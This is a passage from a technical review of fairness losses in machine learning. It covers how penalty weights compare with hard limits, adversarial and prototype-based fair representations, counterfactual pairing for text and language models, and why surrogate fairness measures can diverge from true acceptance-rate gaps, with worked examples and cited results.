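Berk and colleagues reported that on all six of their datasets, the models converged to the best constant predictor as λ increased. This follows from the mathematics of their individual penalty, which squares the difference between the two predictions in every cross-group pair, but not from their other two:

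Group penalty = (average over cross-group pairs of weight(y, y′) × (prediction − prediction′))²

Hybrid penalty = (average difference in pairs where both are positive)² + (average difference in pairs where both are negative)²

In a hypothetical dataset, each group has one repayer and one defaulter. A model predicts 0.8 for the repayer in group A, 0.2 for the defaulter in group A, and 0.5 for both people in group B. Group A's prediction minus group B's is 0.3 for the repayers and −0.3 for the defaulters. With binary outcomes, the other two cross-group pairs have weight zero. The individual penalty is (0.09 + 0.09)/4 = 0.045 and the hybrid penalty is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The group penalty is zero because the differences cancel, even though the model does not distinguish the repayer from the defaulter in group B.

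In a linear model, the difference between two people's predictions is the model's weights, w, multiplied by the differences between their features. Averaging those feature differences over all pairs gives one list, v, so the group penalty is (w · v)². The penalty is zero whenever the weights satisfy one equation, w · v = 0. For example, if v is 1 unit of income and 0.5 units of savings, weights of 1 and −2 satisfy it. The COMPAS data has 19 features, so models with zero group penalty can still vary in 18 independent ways. As λ grows, the model should approach the most accurate of these, which is usually not a constant. The hybrid penalty imposes two equations instead of one.

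The individual penalty imposes one equation for every pair with a positive weight, which normally leaves only a constant model.

The tuning procedure may explain why the models with the group penalty became constant too. Berk and colleagues added a third term to the loss, γ times the size of the model's weights, to prevent overfitting. For each λ, they chose the γ that gave the lowest sum of task loss and weighted fairness loss on data held out from training. Weights that satisfy w · v = 0 on the training data will miss it slightly on new data, and a very large λ turns even a small miss into a large weighted fairness loss. Shrinking all the weights to zero avoids this loss. The paper does report that γ rose with λ, and that a larger γ sometimes made group fairness appear to reduce accuracy more than individual fairness did.

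### The price of fairness

The 2017 experiments were an early attempt to compare the accuracy-fairness frontier, the set of best available trade-offs, across several datasets. They used only linear and logistic regression. The last column describes what happened to accuracy as Berk and colleagues reduced the individual penalty:

| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Groups | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
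| Adult | 32,561 | Income above $50,000 | Gender | Roughly steady |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate | Race | Roughly steady |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | Violent reoffending | Race | Very small, then steep |
| Default | 30,000 | Missed credit card payments | Gender | Very small, then steep |
| Law School | 27,478 | Passing the bar exam | Gender | Roughly steady |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | Length of sentence | Gender | Roughly steady |

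Fairness losses have different scales on different datasets, so the paper defined a "price of fairness" to compare them. Let α be the share of the original model's unfairness that the developer will still accept:

Price of fairness(α) = (lowest task loss with fairness loss ≤ α × original fairness loss) / (original task loss)

In the example with two types of applicant, the original fairness loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the squared error is 0.20. Cutting the fairness loss to a quarter, 0.04, means a gap of 0.2 and a squared error of 0.21, which is 1.05 times the original. Removing the gap altogether raises the squared error to 1.20 times the original. These ratios can understate the effect on decisions. When the gap falls just below 0.2, the lender accepts everyone and its error rate rises by a third, from 30% to 40%.

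Berk and colleagues found that as the weight on fairness grew, error rose only mildly on the COMPAS and Sentencing datasets, and steadily on Communities and Crime and Law School. Training a separate model for each group barely improved the trade-off between accuracy and fairness on most datasets and sometimes made it worse. They concluded that the increase in error depends heavily on the dataset and the chosen fairness criterion.

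### When a weight cannot replace a limit

Weighting the fairness loss can produce the same model as limiting it. In the example with two types of applicant, limiting the squared gap to 0.04 has the same effect as setting λ to 0.25. More generally, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) explain in *Position* that if the task loss and the fairness loss are both convex, meaning that their graphs never curve downwards, then a weight equal to the Lagrange multiplier gives the same solution as the limit.

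Without convexity, there may be no such weight. Suppose a lender can choose between three models and does not want to use lotteries:

| Model | Error rate | Gap | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.74 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.370 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Compromise | 40% | 0.10 | 0.450 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| Reject all | 45% | 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

If the gap is capped at 0.10, the compromise is the most accurate choice. But its total loss is lower than that of "reject all" only when λ is below 0.5, and lower than the original model's only when λ is above about 0.85, so no λ gives it the lowest total loss of the three. As λ increases, the lender switches straight from the original model to rejecting everyone.

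Lotteries fill this hole in the frontier. Using the original model for a randomly chosen 30% or so of applicants and rejecting the rest is more accurate than the compromise model, with the same fairness gap. But at the λ where the original model and "reject all" have equal total loss, every mixture of the two has that same loss, so the lender can't select a particular mixture by setting λ.

Another solution is to combine the losses differently. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (Celik, Raimundo and Valera, 2026) uses a smooth version of the Chebyshev method, which minimises the largest weighted distance between any loss and its best value. In the table, the best error rate is 20.5% and the best gap is 0. With equal weights, the largest distance is 0.33 for the original model, 0.195 for the compromise and 0.245 for "reject all", so this method selects the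 compromise.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that finding a suitable weight takes many training runs. In one test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within a percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the weight during training, using the same 20 numbers as step sizes, and 15 of them reached the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight. They concede that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight.

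Their last objection is that a penalty makes developers less accountable, because lowering λ looks like routine tuning, while relaxing a limit visibly changes the requirement. Dwork and colleagues, by contrast, thought that writing down a joint loss forces a developer to make the trade-off between accuracy and fairness explicit. A weight does show how much accuracy the developer will give up for a unit of fairness, but not how unfair the resulting model will be. A limit is therefore more suitable when a law or policy sets a maximum gap. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a preference with no clear threshold.

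### Why a weight that works once may fail elsewhere

The effect of λ depends on the data. If the two types of applicant repaid with probability 0.9 and 0.2 instead of 0.8 and 0.4, the lender would start accepting everyone at λ = 1.5, six times the previous value. It also depends on the units. Measuring the gap in percentage points makes its square 10,000 times larger, so λ has to be 10,000 times smaller to have the same effect.

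The effect of increasing the weight also depends on the type of model. On credit data from Di Stefano and colleagues, raising μ from 0 to 0.975 cut the gap in acceptance rates between older and younger customers from 0.28 to 0.09 for boosted trees. Precision, the share of accepted customers who did not default, fell from 96% to 89%. For logistic regression, the same increase only reduced the gap from 0.05 to 0.04 and precision from 86% to 85%. Di Stefano and colleagues suspected that logistic regression was too simple to capture the direct effect of age when age was not an input.

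Large weights can also make training unstable. In the example with two types of applicant, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the gap's distance from its best value by 1 − 0.1 × (1 + 4λ) at each step. At λ = 1, this factor is 0.5, so the distance halves. At λ = 5, the factor is −1.1, so each step overshoots the best value and leaves the gap 10% further from it, on the other side.

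Weights that add up to one avoid this problem but slow down learning from the data. At μ = 0.975, the task loss has a weight of only 0.025, and the average score takes about 277 steps to get halfway to its best value, compared with about seven in ordinary training. This may be why Di Stefano and colleagues found it helpful to start training with a small fairness weight and raise it slowly.

Increasing the weight on fairness does not always increase measured fairness. In *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021) trained neural networks to predict reconviction from 156,702 records of people released from prison in Florida. One of their fairness losses compared the false positive rates of black and white people, using average scores as a surrogate. Parity improved at first but declined once the weight exceeded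 0.2, although the fairness loss kept falling. This can happen because lowering someone's score from 0.4 to 0.1 changes the surrogate more than lowering it from 0.51 to 0.49, but only the second change reverses the decision.

Jain and colleagues also tried a surrogate meant to follow the decisions more closely. It kept parity higher, but accuracy fell more and training showed strong signs of instability at high weights. Cubing the original fairness loss worked better because it reduced the influence of small remaining differences.

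### Choosing the balance after training

Trying many weights normally means training many models. Menon and Williamson's threshold rule avoided this in 2017 by combining two trained models with a formula that contains the weight λ. Two methods from 2026 also train the model so that it can be adjusted later.

MOSEL, a method by Celik and colleagues, gives the network the weights on the task loss and the fairness loss as an input. For each training batch, it draws a random pair of weights and uses them to combine the two losses. The first part of the network learns features that work for any pair of weights, and the second part uses the weights to adjust the predictions. After training, the developer can enter any pair of weights and get the corresponding predictions. In theory, training leads to models that no small change can improve on both losses, but a very different model may be much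 better.

They compared MOSEL with COSMOS, an earlier method that also uses a single network, and with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment of an ordinary classifier. The fairness measure was the equal opportunity gap. The numbers show how much of the area between the best and worst combinations of error and unfairness each method covered, so higher is better:

| Dataset | MOSEL, weighted sum | MOSEL, Chebyshev | COSMOS | Adjusted classifier |
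|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.849 | 0.776 | 0.830 | 0.618 |
| COMPAS | 0.568 | 0.560 | 0.567 | 0.645 |
| Credit card default | 0.922 | 0.897 | 0.905 | 0.925 |
| FairFace | 0.701 | 0.734 | 0.176 | 0.708 |

The weighted sum cannot reach some parts of the frontier, but this mattered little on three of the four datasets, where it did better than the Chebyshev version. The advantage over COSMOS was large only on FairFace, and adjusting an ordinary classifier was clearly best on COMPAS.

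*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) uses a separate threshold for each group and trains the model so that a small relaxation of the fairness limit recovers more accuracy. Suppose equal acceptance rates require a threshold of 0.35 in group B. If the lender allows a larger gap in acceptance rates, it can raise that threshold towards 0.5. Rejecting someone with a 36% chance of repaying raises the expected number of correct decisions by 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, while rejecting someone with a 49% chance raises it by only 0.02. The method therefore trains the model to place scores between 0.35 and 0.5 close to 0.35. A second loss keeps the scores accurate.

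On four datasets, Sakata and Fukuchi's method covered more of the area between the best and worst results than Zeng and colleagues' thresholds applied to an ordinary model, scoring 0.82 against 0.73 on CelebA and 0.80 against 0.79 on Adult. It also beat a network that takes the fairness weight as an input. FairBiNN, which needs a new training run for each balance between fairness and accuracy, did better on COMPAS and on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Sakata and Fukuchi's method handles only two groups and two labels, does not cover equalized odds, and needs to know each person's group when making a decision.

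Neither method determines which balance the developer should choose. Celik and colleagues describe this choice as an open problem that gets harder as the number of objectives grows.

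## Which task loss accompanies fairness losses on representations and on pairs of examples?

The fairness losses discussed so far compare a model's scores or decisions across people. Developers can also apply a fairness loss to a model's representation, the list of numbers it computes from an application before making a prediction, or to its answers to two inputs that differ only in a detail such as gender. A constant output also minimises both of these losses. If everyone has the same representation, nobody can tell from it which group a person belongs to, and if every input gets the same answer, every pair gets equal treatment. Developers usually combine these losses with an ordinary task loss, but for representations they can instead use the error in reconstructing the original data. Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2019, and researchers have since adapted the comparison of paired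 inputs to language models.

### Three losses for a fair representation

In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) imagine a trusted party that turns people's records into representations that hide which group each person belongs to, and a company that then trains its own classifier on those representations.

The representation uses a set of K prototypes, which are invented typical applicants. Each real applicant gets a list of K probabilities, which are higher for the prototypes that the applicant resembles more. Training moves the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

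- **Parity loss:** the difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype, added up over all prototypes.
- **Reconstruction loss:** the squared error from rebuilding each applicant's record as a weighted average of the prototypes.
- **Prediction loss:** the log loss of the applicant's score, which is a weighted average of the prototypes' scores.

Suppose there are two prototypes with scores of 0.9 and 0.2. Group A's average probabilities of being assigned to them are 70% and 30%, and group B's are 40% and 60%. The parity loss is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, and the groups' average scores are 0.69 and 0.48. If both groups averaged 55% and 45%, the parity loss would be zero and both average scores would be 0.585. The two averages would be equal whatever scores the prototypes had.

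The parity loss is also zero if all the prototypes are in the same place, because every applicant is then assigned to each prototype with probability 1/K. The prediction loss penalises this solution because everyone gets the same score, and the reconstruction loss penalises it because everyone's record becomes the same average record. Without the prediction loss, the representation could describe applicants well but lose the details that predict repayment. If the reconstruction loss were removed instead, the representation could discard everything unrelated to repayment, so a company with a different task could not use it.

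Zemel and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on the Adult census data. They trained a representation to predict income while hiding gender, then fitted a linear model to predict age from it. Compared with a linear model trained on the original records, accuracy was less than 7% lower, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions was more than 97% smaller. In their main experiments, they fixed the reconstruction weight at 0.01 and tried several weights for the parity and prediction losses, including zero for parity but never for prediction.

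*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (2021) applies the same idea to individual fairness. Its fairness loss moves the representations of similar people closer together, so a constant representation minimises it. The method adds a classification loss to keep the representation useful, and can also add a reconstruction loss when the later task is unknown.

### An adversary that predicts the group

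Comparing averages works for a short list of prototypes, but the representation inside a neural network can reveal a person's group in more complicated ways. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, therefore trained a second network, the adversary, to predict the group from the representation. Training alternates between updating the adversary to improve its predictions and updating the first network to make them worse.

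Edwards and Storkey noted that this game on its own "admits a trivial solution", a constant representation. They added the same two partners as Zemel and colleagues:

total loss = α × reconstruction error + β × adversary's success + γ × prediction error

A developer can set α to zero if nobody will reuse the representation, or γ to zero if there is nothing to predict. For example, Edwards and Storkey set γ to zero when they removed surnames printed on photographs of faces, and used the reconstruction error to preserve the rest of each picture. If both weights are zero, a constant representation minimises the loss again.

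Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, linked the adversary's success to demographic parity by measuring it as:

Adversary's success = (share of group A it identifies correctly) + (share of group B it identifies correctly) − 1

An adversary that makes the same guess about everyone scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The lender accepts 58% of group A and 25% of group B. An adversary that guesses "A" for everyone the lender accepts and "B" for everyone it rejects scores 0.58 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.33, which is the lender's demographic parity loss. An adversary can use any classifier trained on the representation in this way, so if the best adversary scores only 0.05, no such classifier can have a demographic parity loss above 0.05. For equalized odds, the adversary also sees the true label.

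The guarantee requires the best possible adversary, but training produces only a reasonably good one. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) shows that several representations trained against one adversary did not hide the group from a different type of adversary, such as a larger network.

Madras and colleagues tested their method on the medical records of over 60,000 patients. They trained a representation to hide whether a patient was over 70, then used it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim that they had not used in training it. Reconstruction was the only task loss, because setting the weight on prediction to zero worked better in practice. The equalized odds loss was about 20% lower on average than for models trained directly on each kind of claim, and accuracy was only slightly lower than with the other representations they tried. A separate network could still identify the age group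 from the representation 76% of the time, compared with 74% for always guessing the larger group and 79% for an ordinary representation.

The same test included a network trained with a fairness penalty on its final scores. On average, its internal representation was no fairer for the new tasks than that of a network trained without any penalty.

In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) gave the adversary only the model's output, plus the true label for equalized odds. Madras and colleagues point out that, with their measure and a perfect adversary, this is equivalent to adding the fairness loss to the task loss. Zhang and colleagues also removed the part of each task-loss update that would affect the adversary, so that learning the task could not help it, and added a step that increased the adversary's loss.

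Their convergence proof relies on a constant classifier. The model could always make its output useless to the adversary by ignoring its input, so training can only settle at a point where the adversary learns nothing from that output. The proof assumes loss functions with a simple shape, which those of neural networks rarely have. On the Adult data, the method achieved equalized odds to within 1%.

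### Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a model that rated how likely internet comments were to be toxic. The model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, because the word "gay" appeared relatively often in training comments that raters had labelled toxic.

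Their remedy, counterfactual logit pairing, makes a copy of each training comment with the identity word changed and penalises any difference between the model's two answers:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of |logit(comment) − logit(copy)|

The logit of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)). A constant classifier gives a comment and its copy the same logit, so its pairing loss is zero. *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (2023), a guide from Google's machine learning library TensorFlow, lists the method's ability to work on unlabelled data as an advantage. But because the loss doesn't use labels, it cannot distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

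Suppose the training data contains the two sentences about gay and straight people equally often, and raters labelled them toxic 60% and 10% of the time. It also contains an insult aimed at gay people and the same insult aimed at straight people, which raters labelled toxic 95% and 85% of the time. If the model can give each sentence its own score, and the task loss is log loss, training produces these scores:

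| Training objective | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" | Insult, gay people | Insult, straight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss alone | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Pairing loss alone | Any score | Same as "gay" | Any score | Same as "gay" |
| Both, λ = 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Both, λ = 0.125 or more | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the task loss alone and a threshold of 0.5, the model flags "Some people are gay" as toxic. The pairing loss alone allows a score of 0.5 for everything, or even 0.9 for the harmless pair and 0.1 for the insults. With both losses, the higher score in each pair falls by 2λ and the lower one rises by 2λ until they meet. The task loss determines where they meet, so the model can still tell the insults from the harmless sentences. Because the penalty is an absolute difference, a finite weight makes the scores exactly equal.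 In the earlier example with two types of applicant, the squared penalty only brought the applicants' scores closer together.

Garg and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia comments from a set of 160,000, using 35 identity words for the pairing. They then measured the average difference in score between harmless comments from another forum and copies with different identity words:

| Model | Gap, words used in training | Gap, new words |
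|---|---|---|
| No pairing loss | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

The pairing loss nearly eliminated the gap for the words used in training but did much less for new ones. The chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one was about 96% for every model, compared with 50% for a constant classifier. At λ = 5, both example sentences scored 0.14.

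The model with λ = 5 was worse at detecting toxic comments that contained identity words. It missed 83 that the original model had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of the 83, changing the identity word could change the correct answer. For example, "That's so gay" is arguably an insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Applying the pairing loss only to harmless comments didn't solve this, because the model still learned to treat the identity words as nearly interchangeable.

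### Matching groups of scores

MinDiff, a method from Google, compares two groups of examples and does not need matching pairs. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, added a penalty to the task loss based on the similarity between scores:

MinDiff penalty = (average similarity within group A) + (average similarity within group B) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

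The similarity of two scores is e^(−(difference/0.1)²), which is 1 if they are equal. If everyone has the same score, the penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If everyone in group A scores 0.6 and everyone in group B scores 0.5, the penalty is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. The penalty can be above 0 even when the groups have the same average score, such as when everyone in one group scores 0.5 while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half 0.8.

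According to TensorFlow's guide, MinDiff uses three batches of data in each training step. It computes the task loss on an ordinary batch and the fairness penalty on the other two, one from each group. The developer therefore needs group labels for only some of the training data, and the model does not need them to make predictions. When the goal is to equalise false positive rates, the group batches contain only people whose true label is negative.

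Prost and colleagues tested MinDiff on the Adult data with a small neural network, averaging 20 training runs for each fairness weight. An earlier version penalised the correlation between scores and group membership. As its weight rose, the gap in false positive rates between men and women fell from 0.14 to 0.02. Accuracy fell from 85% to 65%, below the roughly 76% that a constant classifier achieves by predicting that nobody earns over $50,000. The similarity-based penalty brought the gap below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%. Prost and colleagues suspected that the correlation penalty did worse because it matched only the mean and variance of the scores.

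*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) still combines MinDiff with log loss as the task loss, and trains models with 17 fairness weights between 0 and 10. With more than two groups, it compares each group's scores with the overall distribution.

### Worst-case versions of each person

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, built the comparison between similar people into the task loss. Their method searches for the small changes to people's records that raise the task loss most, then trains the model on the changed records. Its distance measure counts changes to sensitive details, such as gender, as small and changes to anything else as large.

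For example, suppose an applicant who would repay gets a score of 0.9, but would get 0.6 if the application listed a different gender. The ordinary log loss is 0.11, but the worst-case loss is 0.51. A model that gave the applicant 0.8 in both cases would have a worst-case loss of 0.22, so it does better on the training objective.

No change to the record affects a constant score of 0.5, so the difference between its worst-case loss and its ordinary loss, the part due to unfairness, is zero. But its worst-case loss is 0.69, the highest of the three. The method therefore needs no separate task loss to rule out a useless constant.

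### Paired prompts for language models

A language model can also give different answers when a prompt mentions a different race or gender. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, trained a small model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. Alongside the fairness loss, they used a common form of reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers, a separate reward model scores their quality, and training makes the better answers more likely. A small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

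They tried several ways of adding fairness to this objective, including:

- **Response matching** penalises differences between the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word under the two prompts, with a weight of 0.1.
- **Reward matching** penalises half the squared difference between the average rewards for the two prompts.

A model that ignored its prompt would receive no response-matching penalty, and one that answered both prompts in a pair equally badly would receive no reward-matching penalty. The ordinary reward trains the model to give helpful answers.

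Another problem with reward matching is that the reward model is biased. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white person instead of a black person, or a man instead of a woman. The averages for two prompts can therefore differ even when the answers are equally good. A "transformed" version of reward matching swaps words such as "he" and "she" in the answers to one prompt, then scores both sets of answers under the other prompt.

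Demir and colleagues started with a language model that they had fine-tuned on conversations that never mentioned people, and which they describe as "invariant and unhelpful". After 1,000 steps of training on the reward alone, the model was more helpful but treated the groups less equally. Three AI judges gave this reward-only model the lowest marks on all four measures, which covered the substance of the advice, the tone, assumptions about the person's abilities and unrequested comments about race or gender.

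On prompts that did not mention people, all the matching methods achieved a reward similar to that of ordinary training. The transformed version of reward matching got the highest marks from the judges. None of the methods preserved the starting model's equal treatment. Raising the fairness weight in the transformed version from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered both the reward and the judges' marks.

Response matching did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests but much worse on open-ended answers. One model trained this way wrote largely about gender inclusion when asked about the role of a "female change management executive", but not when asked about a male one. The average difference in next-word probabilities was tiny, but small differences early in an answer can change the rest of it.

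Some prompts should get different answers depending on race or gender, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. Demir and colleagues therefore labelled each of their 2,582 pairs by whether race or gender mattered to the answer. In a further experiment, they applied the fairness term only to pairs where it did not matter and trained on the ordinary reward for the rest. Answers that should depend on race or gender stayed close to their starting quality, whereas they got worse under ordinary training. However, this method did worse than ordinary training on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was to treat the groups differently.

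Other methods train the model towards a fixed target. Demir and colleagues describe 2025 work by Irpan and colleagues, who take the model's answer to a prompt without the biasing detail and train the model to give the same answer when the detail is present. A model that gave every prompt the same answer would miss most of these targets, so the consistency loss also serves as a task loss. This works only if the prompt has a version without the detail and the model already answers that version well.

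## Why can a model pass the fairness test used in training and still be unfair?

A model can reach zero fairness loss in training and still accept one group far more often than another. This can happen because developers usually train on a smooth approximation of the acceptance rate, called a surrogate, which can be equal across groups when the acceptance rates are not. It can also happen because developers compute the loss on past applicants, and acceptance rates that match among them may not match among new ones.

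### How average scores can match when decisions don't

Suppose scores can be any number, as logits can, and the lender accepts everyone who scores above zero. The acceptance rate counts each applicant as 1 or 0, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it.

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, avoided the count by limiting the covariance between an applicant's group and their score:

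Covariance = average of (z − average z) × score, where z is 1 in group A and −1 in group B

This is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average scores, so in effect it replaces the 1 or 0 with the score. Donini and colleagues used nearly the same constraint in 2018. This linear surrogate is easy to optimise, and Zafar and colleagues reported that it gave fine-grained control over fairness, often with a small loss of accuracy.

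Now take four applicants from group A with scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four from group B with scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3. Both averages are zero, so the linear surrogate is zero, but the lender accepts 25% of group A and 75% of group B. The table shows what happens when the lender adds the same number to every score:

| Added to every score | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | True gap (A − B) | Linear surrogate | Convex-concave surrogate |
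|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 25% | 0% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 25% | 75% | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that this holds for any data. The intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score, shifts both groups' average scores equally, so it cancels out of the linear surrogate. But it can determine whether the lender accepts everyone, nobody or very unequal shares of the two groups.

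The surrogate in the last column, from a later paper by Zafar and colleagues, counts positive scores as zero and leaves negative scores unchanged. It does respond to the intercept, but it is also zero for the original scores, where the true gap is largest, and it has the wrong sign when the lender subtracts 2. It also makes the training problem "convex-concave", so an algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best.

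In 2019, Wu and colleagues proposed using two surrogates, an upper bound and a lower bound on the true gap. The upper bound replaces the count with max(0, 1 + score), and the lower bound replaces it with min(1, score). In the example, the bounds are −2 and 1, and the true gap is −0.5. If a developer could bring both bounds close to zero, the true gap would be close to zero too.

The two replacement functions differ by at least 1 at every score, so the bounds are always at least 2 apart. Even for a constant classifier, whose true gap is zero, the bounds are no tighter than −1 and 1. Wu and colleagues therefore set looser limits on the bounds, calculated from the gap the developer will accept. On an artificial dataset of 600 points, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could meet both limits if the accepted gap was 1.13 or less. A gap in acceptance rates cannot exceed 1, so the limits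 could not guarantee anything useful on that dataset.

### Flexible models and the SearchFair method

A flexible model can satisfy the linear surrogate by changing a few scores. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group and group A's average score is 1 point higher. The model can make the averages match by raising the score of one accepted applicant in group B by 100 points, which doesn't change any decisions.

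Lohaus and colleagues saw this problem on 1,000 records from the Adult census data. When the model was flexible, tightening the limit on the linear surrogate had no effect on the true gap. Tightening helped only after they restricted the model's complexity, so the true gap depended more on a setting meant to prevent overfitting than on the fairness limit. Donini and colleagues had proved that the surrogate is accurate under a certain condition, but a developer can check that condition only after training, when computing the true gap is just as easy.

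The remedy that Lohaus and colleagues propose, SearchFair, still trains on a surrogate but uses the true gap to choose its weight:

total loss = task loss + λ × surrogate for the signed gap + β × size of the model's weights

The signed gap has no absolute value around it, so if the ordinary model favours group A, raising λ shifts decisions in favour of group B and keeps doing so after the rates have matched. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the true gap changes continuously with λ if the total loss is strongly convex and some technical conditions hold. So if the gap is positive at λ = 0 and negative at λ = 1, it must be zero somewhere in between. SearchFair finds that point by halving the interval ten times and measuring the true gap each time.

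The experiments tested the method on six datasets, with ten repetitions each. The table gives test results under demographic parity for a flexible model that scores people by their similarity to past cases. For CelebA, the model predicted whether someone was smiling from 38 written attributes instead of the photograph.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate: its value | Linear surrogate: true gap | SearchFair: true gap | Linear surrogate: error rate | SearchFair: error rate | Constant: error rate |
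|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 15% | 17% | 48% |
| Dutch census | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 20% | 23% | 48% |
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 35% | 40% | 46% |
| Communities and Crime | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 20% | 32% | 34% |
| Adult | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 18% | 24% | 24% |

On CelebA, training with the linear surrogate brought the surrogate almost to zero but only reduced the true fairness gap from 0.20 to 0.17. SearchFair nearly closed the gap and kept most of the accuracy. On Adult, SearchFair closed the gap by producing a nearly constant classifier, as did every fairness method when the model was linear. SearchFair's guarantee covers only fairness, so a constant classifier satisfies it.

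A model trained on the Adult data can avoid this outcome. Jain and colleagues trained a neural network on it that predicted high incomes for women and men at almost exactly the same rate, with 83% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the best constant classifier. Lohaus and colleagues had left out several features, including capital gains and losses, which may explain why their models had so little information for predicting income.

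SearchFair's proof does not cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. The two-player method that uses the true rate to set the penalty does not require convex losses and was about as fair in these tests. A simpler remedy is to choose the model's other settings by their true gap. When Lohaus and colleagues discarded settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy and took the fairest of the rest, the linear surrogates did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets. The surrogates still failed on CelebA when the model was linear.

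### Surrogates that follow the decisions more closely

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the problem to people whose scores are far from the threshold. Each of them counts once in the acceptance rate but can have a very large effect on the average score. In tests with a linear surrogate, they made up 7.6% of the Adult data, 5.1% of COMPAS and 0.8% of a bank marketing dataset, and the model accepted nearly all of them.

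Their surrogate keeps every value between 0 and 1:

surrogate value = 1/(1 + e^(−w × score))

A larger w makes the curve more like a step. For the eight applicants above, the true gap is −0.50, while the surrogate gap is −0.12 when w = 1 and −0.49 when w = 5. If every value is within γ of the correct 0 or 1, the surrogate gap is within 2γ of the true one.

However, a steep curve is almost flat away from the threshold, which is the problem surrogates were meant to solve. For an applicant with a score of 3, the slope is 0.045 when w = 1 but about 0.0000015 when w = 5, so training can barely change that applicant's score. Yao and colleagues recommend a moderate w and accept that the surrogate will be inaccurate for a few people near the threshold. On three datasets, their surrogate generally gave fairer models than the linear one and two other unbounded surrogates, with similar accuracy and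 less variation between runs.

They also tried multiplying one group's surrogate by a factor that they updated until the surrogate gap equalled the true gap. This made the unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair.

Other researchers have worked on ensuring that a limit on the surrogate also limits actual unfairness. In *SLIDE*, Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) designed a surrogate constraint for which the trained model satisfies the true constraint as the amount of data grows. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) places hard limits on smooth, step-like surrogates. Rescaling these surrogates brought the models' actual disparity much closer to the specified limit.

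Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, instead study the task loss and the surrogate together, and ask when minimising their sum gives the best trade-off between the true error rate and the true gap. For demographic parity, the main requirement is that, at the threshold, the difference in the task loss's slope between the two labels equals the difference in the surrogate's slope between the two groups. For log loss, the slopes at a score of zero are −1/2 for someone who repays and 1/2 for someone who defaults, a difference of 1.

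A linear surrogate with the right scale can meet this requirement, and the resulting decisions then follow Menon and Williamson's threshold rule. This result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each applicant the best score. It is compatible with Lohaus and colleagues' finding that a linear surrogate of zero is poor evidence of equal acceptance rates. When the surrogate is used as a penalty, it can still lead to the right decisions for a given weight, but the developer has to measure the true gap to choose that weight.

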